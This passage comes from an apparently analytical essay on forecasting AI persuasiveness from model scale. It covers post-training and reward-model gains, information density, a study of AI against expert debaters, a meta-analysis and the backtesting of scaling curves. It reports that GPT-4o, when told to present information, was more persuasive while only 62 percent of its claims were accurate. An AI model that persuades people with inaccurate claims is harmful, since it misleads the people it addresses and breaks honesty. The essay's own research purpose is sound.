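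In the table above, a straight line fitted to the five models with the least compute rises by about 2.7 points per tenfold increase in compute, and one fitted to the other five rises by about 1.5. The curve may therefore flatten as compute grows, but ten models are too few to establish that the difference is real. Even if it is, a slope of 1.5 is close to the overall 1.59, so the study's forecast would barely change unless the curve kept flattening.

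### Post-training against scale

Changes in post-training and prompting produced gains similar to those Hackenburg forecasts from 10 or 100 times the compute of the leading models of early 2025.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| 10 times the compute (forecast) | 1.59 |
| 100 times the compute (forecast) | 3.19 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.15 |
| Qwen1.5-72B with its developer's post-training instead of the uniform kind | 2.42 |
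| Reward model added to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.04 |
| Reward model added to Llama 3.1 405B | 2.12 |
| Reward model added to developer-tuned models (average) | 0.63 |
| Prompt to provide information instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |

The paper reports that the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o is 3.50 points, larger than the gain forecast from a hundredfold increase in compute. That figure includes conversations in which both versions had help from a reward model (explained below). Without that help, the gap is 3.15 points (interval 2.32 to 3.99), about equal to the hundredfold forecast and clearly larger than the tenfold one. The comparison also assumes that the two versions are the same size, which OpenAI has not confirmed.

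The two versions of Qwen1.5-72B are a cleaner comparison because both started from the same pre-trained model. The version with the developer's post-training was 2.42 points more persuasive than the one with uniform post-training. That gap is larger than the 1.8-point lead that the log-linear slope gives the two commercial models over the largest open ones in the single-message study. Only the commercial models in that study had their developers' post-training. If this post-training matters as much for single messages as it does in conversation, it could account for the entire 1.8 points, and the returns to size might already have been close to zero at the top of the range. The study's pilot found no advantage from developer post-training, but it tested only a 7-billion-parameter model.

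The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The researchers also tried training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but the gain of 0.26 points was not significant.

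With the reward model choosing its replies, Llama 3.1 8B went from 5.9 to 9.0 points. Hackenburg describes it as at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. However, a version of GPT-4o evaluated every reply, so the combined system is not small. The result shows that people with modest resources could build a very persuasive system, but not that an 8-billion-parameter model can match GPT-4o by itself.

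The reward model helped developer-tuned models much less. According to the study, this may be because their replies are more alike, which leaves less to choose from. Gains from this kind of selection may therefore also shrink as post-training improves.

Effects this large are a serious problem for forecasters because developers change their post-training with every release, and a curve over compute does not account for that. Grok-3 had an estimated 12 times the compute of GPT-4o, yet it was 2.7 points *less* persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Even if the forecast of 1.59 points for ten times the compute is right about the effect of scale, it could easily be wrong about the next model.

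### Information density

The study also examined what the successful models had in common. It randomly assigned each model one of eight prompts, including instructions to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or present facts and evidence. The facts and evidence prompt worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible.

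Prompts that led models to make more factual claims also tended to make them more persuasive. Hackenburg calls the number of checkable claims in a conversation its information density, and estimates that each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasive effect. Across all the models, prompts and training methods, information density accounted for 44 percent of the explainable variation in persuasiveness. The claims did not have to be true, and when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to present information, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts.

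But information density explains little of the reward model's benefit. Among the Llama models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would be worth about 0.35 points. The actual gain was 2.32 points, so the reward model must also have improved something else, perhaps by selecting claims that suited each listener. Since post-training can work through more than one mechanism, its gains might continue even if the number of claims reached a limit.

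The single-message study did not count claims. Its models all wrote to a target of about 200 words, so they had limited room for more facts, and the researchers could learn little from differences in length. A larger model that can draw on more evidence may gain little from it in such a short text.

### Expert persuaders and a limit on speed and length

Changing a suspected cause and observing what happens gives stronger evidence than adjusting for it, as the single-message study did with task completion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) changed how much text a model could produce. Its experiments compared recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several groups of human persuaders in text conversations about UK policies. The models had instructions to provide information, the strategy that had worked best in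 the earlier study.

AI was 8.2 points more persuasive than ordinary online workers, 5.6 points more than the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. It was also 4.6 points more persuasive than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed how the AI had argued and what it would have said in their place. After this coaching, they were still 4.1 points less persuasive than the AI.

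The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. So in one condition, the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned also fell sharply, while their ratings of how understood they felt fell only about half as much.

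This is good evidence that the AI's advantage depended on how much it could write and how fast. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot separate their effects. It also does not prove that the number of claims caused the advantage, since longer replies differ in other ways too. However, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than word count did when the researchers included both in one analysis.

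The results suggest that adding claims also has diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 came with a gain of 4.2 points, while the earlier estimate of 0.30 points per claim would predict 7.5. If persuasion instead rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, as the researchers plotted it, each doubling adds about 2.6 points. Another doubling may be hard to achieve even with a larger model, because people would still have to read the text at their own speed. The unrestricted AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, which would take about eight minutes to read at a typical speed, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

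The expert study does not contain a size curve. It did not set out to compare models by scale, and its models came from different companies, which do not disclose their sizes. The models' larger effects, averaging 13.9 points across the first two experiments, could come from more compute, better post-training or the consistent use of the best prompt. The effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who responded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again five to ten months later. At that rate, a 5-point gain from a larger model would shrink to less than 1 point.

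### A meta-analysis that found no difference between models

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) appears to contradict both the size effect and the advantage over humans. It pooled 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI and humans were equally persuasive on average. It also grouped the comparisons by model (GPT-3 and 3.5, GPT-4, and Claude 3) and found no significant difference between the groups.

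The data are far too sparse to show that newer and larger models bring no benefit, since each group contains only three to five comparisons. The estimated difference between the GPT-3 and GPT-4 groups is 0.06 standard deviations in favor of GPT-4, with an interval from 0.12 in favor of GPT-3 to 0.25 in favor of GPT-4. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale, as in the single-message study, GPT-4 could be anywhere from 3.6 points less persuasive than GPT-3 to 7.5 points more. That range includes both zero and the log-linear curve's estimate of 2.9 points per tenfold increase in size.

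The groups also differ in format, with single messages in all the GPT-3 comparisons and conversations in all the Claude comparisons. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for format and topic, the result reversed, and the GPT-3 group was significantly more persuasive than the GPT-4 group. They warn that this analysis may overfit because it estimates six coefficients from 12 data points. Every comparison also measures AI relative to humans, so a model can look worse because the humans in its comparison were more persuasive. The meta-analysis should therefore hardly change anyone's forecast about model size.

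The meta-analysis's finding that AI and humans are equally persuasive does not conflict with the expert study. The meta-analysis covers studies found by May 2025, which mostly used older models and often used short texts. When the expert study restricted the AI to short, slow replies, the AI also tied with the study's best human persuaders.

### How firm the ceiling on single messages is

These studies make it more plausible that size adds little to the persuasiveness of single messages. Small models failed partly because they did not do the task, which the leading models of 2024 could already do. A 200-word message also leaves little room for the large volume of information that makes recent models so persuasive in conversation. But none of the later studies measured single messages across a range of model sizes. The closest evidence is from the conversation study, where a 200-word message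 moved readers by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did. These figures come from separate experiments on different sets of issues, so the difference between them is weak evidence about the effect of scale.

The studies also don't establish how much post-training could improve a single message, but data from Hackenburg and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Messages varied in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 3.42 points, even after accounting for the model and the issue. The best of 12 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. Always picking the most persuasive of 12 such messages would therefore gain about 5.6 points, nearly as much as the log-linear curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in size. If the messages were picked using scores that had a correlation of only 0.4 with the true effects, the gain would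 still be 2.2 points.

The calculation is probably too optimistic for leading models, since part of the variation comes from small models that sometimes wrote nonsense. An experiment could test whether 200-word texts already persuade readers as much as they can, or whether models could write more persuasive messages than they do after ordinary post-training. Models of several sizes would each write a dozen messages per issue, and researchers would compare the messages chosen by a reward model with randomly selected ones.

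## Testing extrapolations against larger models

Nobody can check a forecast for a model with 3 trillion parameters before measuring one, but researchers can test the forecasting method on models they have already measured. In a backtest, they treat the largest of these models as if they did not exist yet:

1. Set aside every model above a chosen size.
2. Fit the candidate curves to the smaller models, without using the hidden results for any decision.
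3. Use each curve to predict the hidden models' scores.
4. Compare the errors with those of a simple baseline, such as a forecast that larger models will do no better than the best of the smaller ones.

Forecasts need to be compared with a simple baseline because a small error may be easy to achieve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of forecasting test scores. On the knowledge test MMLU, one flexible curve had an average error of 4.0 percentage points, slightly worse than the 3.9 points from always predicting the average score in the training data.

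### A backtest with persuasion data

Hackenburg's study of conversations gives the persuasive effects of ten models with identical post-training, from Qwen1.5-0.5B to Llama 3.1 405B, which is enough data for a small example. The table shows what least-squares fits to the eight models with the least training compute would have predicted for the other two. The baseline is the average effect of the three largest models in the fit.

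| | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute compared with the largest model in the fit | 4.9 times | 28 times | |
| Measured effect (points) | 8.0 | 8.7 | |
| Log-linear forecast | 8.5 | 10.5 | 1.1 |
| Log-logistic forecast | 6.8 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| Baseline forecast (no further gain) | 6.3 | 6.3 | 2.1 |

Both curves beat the baseline, so the smaller models' scores are of some use in predicting those of the larger models. The log-logistic curve fitted the eight smaller models slightly better, with a typical error of 0.66 points compared with 0.72, but it predicted the hidden models slightly worse. For Llama 3.1 405B, the log-linear forecast was 1.8 points too high and the log-logistic 1.8 points too low.

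This test is too small to choose between the curves. Both hidden models are from the Llama family, while seven of the eight models used in the fit are Qwen models, so a difference between families could explain part of the errors.

### Why leaving out one model at a time is an easier test

Leaving out one model at a time mostly tests interpolation, as it did with the single-message data. For the ten models above, the log-linear curve has an average error of only 0.7 points. The error is 1.5 points when we leave out Llama 3.1 405B, the only case where the curve has to predict a model larger than all those it was fitted to.

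Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting both kinds of error, as Baron and colleagues did for their formula for training on repeated text. They tested it by leaving out one combination of model size, text and number of passes at a time, and separately by fitting only the runs that used less compute and predicting those that used more. They say earlier researchers did not correct the formula that predicted rising loss at large budgets, because those researchers had studied only small budgets, where loss was still falling.

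The accuracy of an extrapolation also depends on how much larger the hidden models are than those used in the fit. In *Predictable Scale*, Li and colleagues repeatedly predicted the loss of models with 6.4 billion parameters, each time including larger models in the fit. The error was 0.60 percent when the hidden models were 3.4 times the size of the largest fitted model (1.9 billion parameters), and 0.06 percent when they were 1.2 times its size (5.4 billion), although the later fits also had more data. Backtest results should therefore always include this size ratio.

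### From a tenfold test to a hundredfold claim

A successful test over a tenfold increase in model size gives only limited support to a forecast over a hundredfold increase, because errors from a wrong curve usually grow faster than the distance extrapolated. Suppose a log-linear curve predicts a gain of 2.9 points for each tenfold increase, but the real gain shrinks by a fifth each time, to 2.3 points and then 1.9. The forecast is 0.6 points too high after the first increase and 1.6 after the second. A backtest with one or two held-out models would probably not detect the first error, because scores for models of the same size differ by about 1 point.

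Experiments on loss show the same pattern. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters, fitted the loss formula to them, and tested it on a model of 268 million, about eight times the size of the largest of these. The forecast was accurate only after an extensive search for good training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they found no usable trend. With 64 the trend was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it extrapolated accurately.

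They then repeated the fit on independent samples, each with 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, because the estimated floor varied widely between samples.

This uncertainty can reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared two designs that differ in where the network rescales its internal values. The design that was worse at every tested size would eventually overtake the other if each had its own floor, but would stay behind if they shared one. It was unclear from the data which assumption was right, so the researchers relied on the comparison within the tested range.

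In principle, the single-message persuasion data could be used to test a hundredfold extrapolation, by fitting a curve to models of up to 3 billion parameters and predicting the results of the two commercial models, which are assumed to have 300 billion. But only eight models are that small, six of them from the Pythia family, and small models are the most likely to write garbled or off-topic messages. A failed forecast would be weak evidence about extrapolating from today's much better models, and a successful one could easily be luck.

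### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

AI developers have also made forecasts for models that did not exist yet. OpenAI used far smaller training runs to predict the final loss of GPT-4, released in 2023, and its success rate on a subset of coding problems. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI made the coding forecast by fitting a power law to the average logarithm of the success rate, using runs with a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also noted that success on individual problems can fall as models grow, even when the average improves smoothly.

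OpenAI also described a task on which larger models reversed the trend among smaller ones, so a curve fitted to the smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction. Together, these cases suggest that a forecast over a thousandfold range can work for an average over many problems. They do not show how often such forecasts work, because they cover only one model and a few measures that its developer chose.

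Meta forecast the multiple-choice scores of Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, in two steps. It first related training compute to the model's loss on the correct answers, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into accuracy. This is reasonable because loss tends to change more smoothly than accuracy, but an error in the first step carries over into the second. If accuracy rises by 1 point for every 0.01 reduction in loss, a loss forecast that is off by 0.02 shifts the predicted accuracy by 2 points, in addition to any error from the S-curve.

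Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, compared two-step methods with curves that predict accuracy directly from compute. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted both to the runs that used up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, and predicted accuracy for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The table shows results averaged over their benchmarks, in percentage points of accuracy. The broken power law is a curve that can change slope once.

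| Method | Typical error on the runs in the fit | Average error on larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, simple power law | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Direct, broken power law | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Two steps, linear second step | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Two steps, S-shaped second step | 1.7 | 4.7 |

The direct methods had less than half the error of the two-step methods. The broken power law fitted the smaller runs best but predicted the larger ones less accurately than the simple curve. The log-logistic curve had the same problem in the conversation example. This is direct evidence against choosing a forecast mainly by how well its curve fits, and good fit was the main reason for preferring the log-logistic forecast of single-message persuasion.

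However, the simple curve was not reliably better on individual benchmarks. In a separate comparison on twelve of them, each of the two direct curves was more accurate on six. The largest errors were on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the simple curve missed by 5.6 points and the broken one by 8.1.

### How many tasks scale predictably

Krajewski and colleagues wrote their paper partly in response to a much more pessimistic one, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), in which Lourie, Hu and Cho reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Performance followed a straight line, after a simple transformation of the model's loss, on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39 percent). On the other 28, it got worse with scale, changed direction, was too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly.

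Details of the experiment also changed the results. Ten of the tasks appeared in a second study that used some of the same training text. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one study and scaled smoothly in the other. The two studies used different numbers of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss.

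The 39 percent figure is the share of tasks that fit one family of curves in results from a single set of models, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts. An S-shaped curve might have predicted some of the sudden jumps.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models with the same recipe and, for the main comparison, the same ratio of text to parameters. They used twelve popular benchmarks and fitted the simple curve only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. They acknowledge that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. When they switched to training text with little code or mathematics, scores on those subjects fell to chance. Their results show that forecasts can work under uniform conditions once a model has started to succeed at a task.

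A 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind the 39 percent figure, supports this. They trained a small neural network to forecast scores on 66 tasks from the first fifth of a model's training run. Its average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for ordinary S-shaped curves. The researchers gave the S-curves the true later loss, so errors in forecasting loss cannot be the only problem with two-step methods. The S-curves correctly predicted which of two training setups would end up better about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

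The S-curves' errors were about four times as large for unfamiliar model families as for new training runs of familiar models. The persuasion forecast could have a similar problem, because its data come from five families trained on different text, and a future 3-trillion-parameter model will probably belong to none of them.

Forecasts can also fail because the field changes. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), using thousands of existing post-trained models. For six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the score that 98 percent of models fall below at each level of compute, then checked whether 98 percent of models from the following months also fell below the curve. The share was off by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a baseline that ignored compute. The curve was stable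 on four benchmarks, but newer models kept exceeding it in mathematics.

The improvement over the baseline is modest, and an error of 2 points is large when only 2 percent of models should lie above the curve. The researchers tested new models only within the range of compute they had fitted. Their result therefore concerns progress over time at a given amount of compute, while the persuasion forecast depends on the curve holding for both later and larger models.

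### Curves with breaks

Caballero and colleagues proposed broken neural scaling laws for trends that change direction or suddenly become steeper. On a plot with logarithmic axes for both size and score, where an unbounded power law is a straight line, a broken law is a chain of straight segments with a smooth bend, or break, between each pair. With one break, the formula is

*y* = *a* + *bx*^(−*c*₀) × (1 + (*x*/*d*)^(1/*f*))^(−*c*₁*f*).

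Here *x* is the quantity that grows, such as model size or the amount of training data, and *a* is the limit that the score approaches. The constants *b* and *c*₀ set the height and slope of the first segment. The break is at *d*, *c*₁ is the change in slope there, and *f* determines how gradual the bend is. Each further break adds three constants.

Caballero and colleagues compared the broken law with four simpler formulas by using each to predict results for larger amounts of training data. The broken law was the most accurate on 69 percent of 72 image-classification tasks and 75 percent of 20 language tasks, but its predictions were not always close. For one network on a small image-recognition test, it was typically off by about 24 percent, compared with 13 percent for a simple power law.

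The formula also cannot predict a break from data that stop well before it. When *x* is much smaller than *d*, the last factor in the formula is almost exactly 1. For example, take a fairly sharp break with *f* = 0.2 and *c*₁ = 0.5. The effect of the coming break on the score, leaving aside the limit *a*, is then

| Position | Effect of the break on the score |
|---|---|
| A quarter of the way to the break | 0.01% |
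| Halfway to the break | 0.3% |
| At the break | 7% |
| Twice as far as the break | 29% |

A researcher whose largest model is a quarter of the size at which the break occurs would need to measure scores to within a hundredth of a percent to detect it. Curves with a break just beyond the data and curves with no break fit such data equally well. A very gradual break is easier to detect because it affects scores at smaller model sizes.

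Caballero and colleagues encountered this limit when they trained models to add four-digit numbers. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate the later results accurately only if the fit included runs with at least 720.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to several quantities at once, such as parameters, training text, training steps and learning rate. The extended formula combines broken power laws, with separate terms for a shortage of any one quantity, for overfitting (learning peculiarities of the training data that do not carry over to new data) and for badly chosen training settings. On held-out results, it was the most accurate formula on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks, but most of the formulas it was compared with were simplified versions of it. In a more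 informative comparison, on runs from the Chinchilla project, its typical error in predicting loss was 0.4 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues.

The extended formula has the same limitation. Even on a simulated task without noise, it could extrapolate past a break only when the data came close enough to that break. More runs at the same sizes therefore would not solve the problem.

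Caballero, Jaini and colleagues decide how many breaks to include in a curve by backtesting on the available data. They hold back some of the larger runs, fit curves with different numbers of breaks to the rest, and keep the number that best predicts the runs they held back. They then refit that curve to all the data to make the forecast. Persuasion researchers could use the same procedure to choose between a log-linear and a log-logistic curve, although 24 models are too few to support a formula with many breaks.

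### An experiment to decide between the persuasion curves

The best test of the single-message forecast would be to repeat the 2024 experiment with much larger models. For a model with 3 trillion active parameters, the log-linear forecast is a gain of 2.9 points and the log-logistic forecast is a gain of less than 1 point, so the experiment would have to detect a difference of about 2 points.

Measuring one model of each size would not be enough to detect a 2-point difference reliably. With 30 messages and 2,400 readers per model, as for the largest models in 2024, each estimate would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, based on the earlier estimates of sampling error and of variation between messages and between models. Researchers would need about seven models of each size to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Doubling the number of readers would reduce that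 only to about six, because most of the variation comes from the models and their messages.

At 30 trillion parameters, the forecasts differ by about 4.5 points, and two models of each size would be enough, but models that large would be far harder to build. A more practical test would spread the available models over several sizes from about 100 billion parameters upward, ideally within one family with the same design and training text at every size.

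The experiment would work as follows:

1. Choose models with published parameter counts and downloadable base versions, and give them all the same post-training.
2. Include several of the original 24 models, because public opinion on the ten issues may have changed since 2024.
3. Before collecting data, publish each curve's forecast with its range, along with the baseline forecast of no gain.
4. Keep the original study's message length, random assignment and control group.
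5. Compare the forecasts' errors, and publish the result for every model.

Mixture-of-experts models would complicate the comparison because their size can be measured by total or active parameters. The log-linear slope predicts that Kimi K3 will be 2.8 points more persuasive than a dense 300-billion-parameter model if persuasiveness depends on its 2.8 trillion total parameters, but 1.3 points less persuasive if it depends on its 104 billion active ones. Testing Kimi K3 would therefore help more with choosing the measure of size than with choosing the curve. But better training methods since 2024 could raise its score and make total parameters look like the better measure.

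A gain of about 3 points from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters would be strong evidence against the log-logistic forecast, and a gain near zero would be strong evidence against the log-linear one. But a measured gain of 1 to 1.5 points would be compatible with either curve, because the confidence interval for the log-linear gain starts at 1.5 points.
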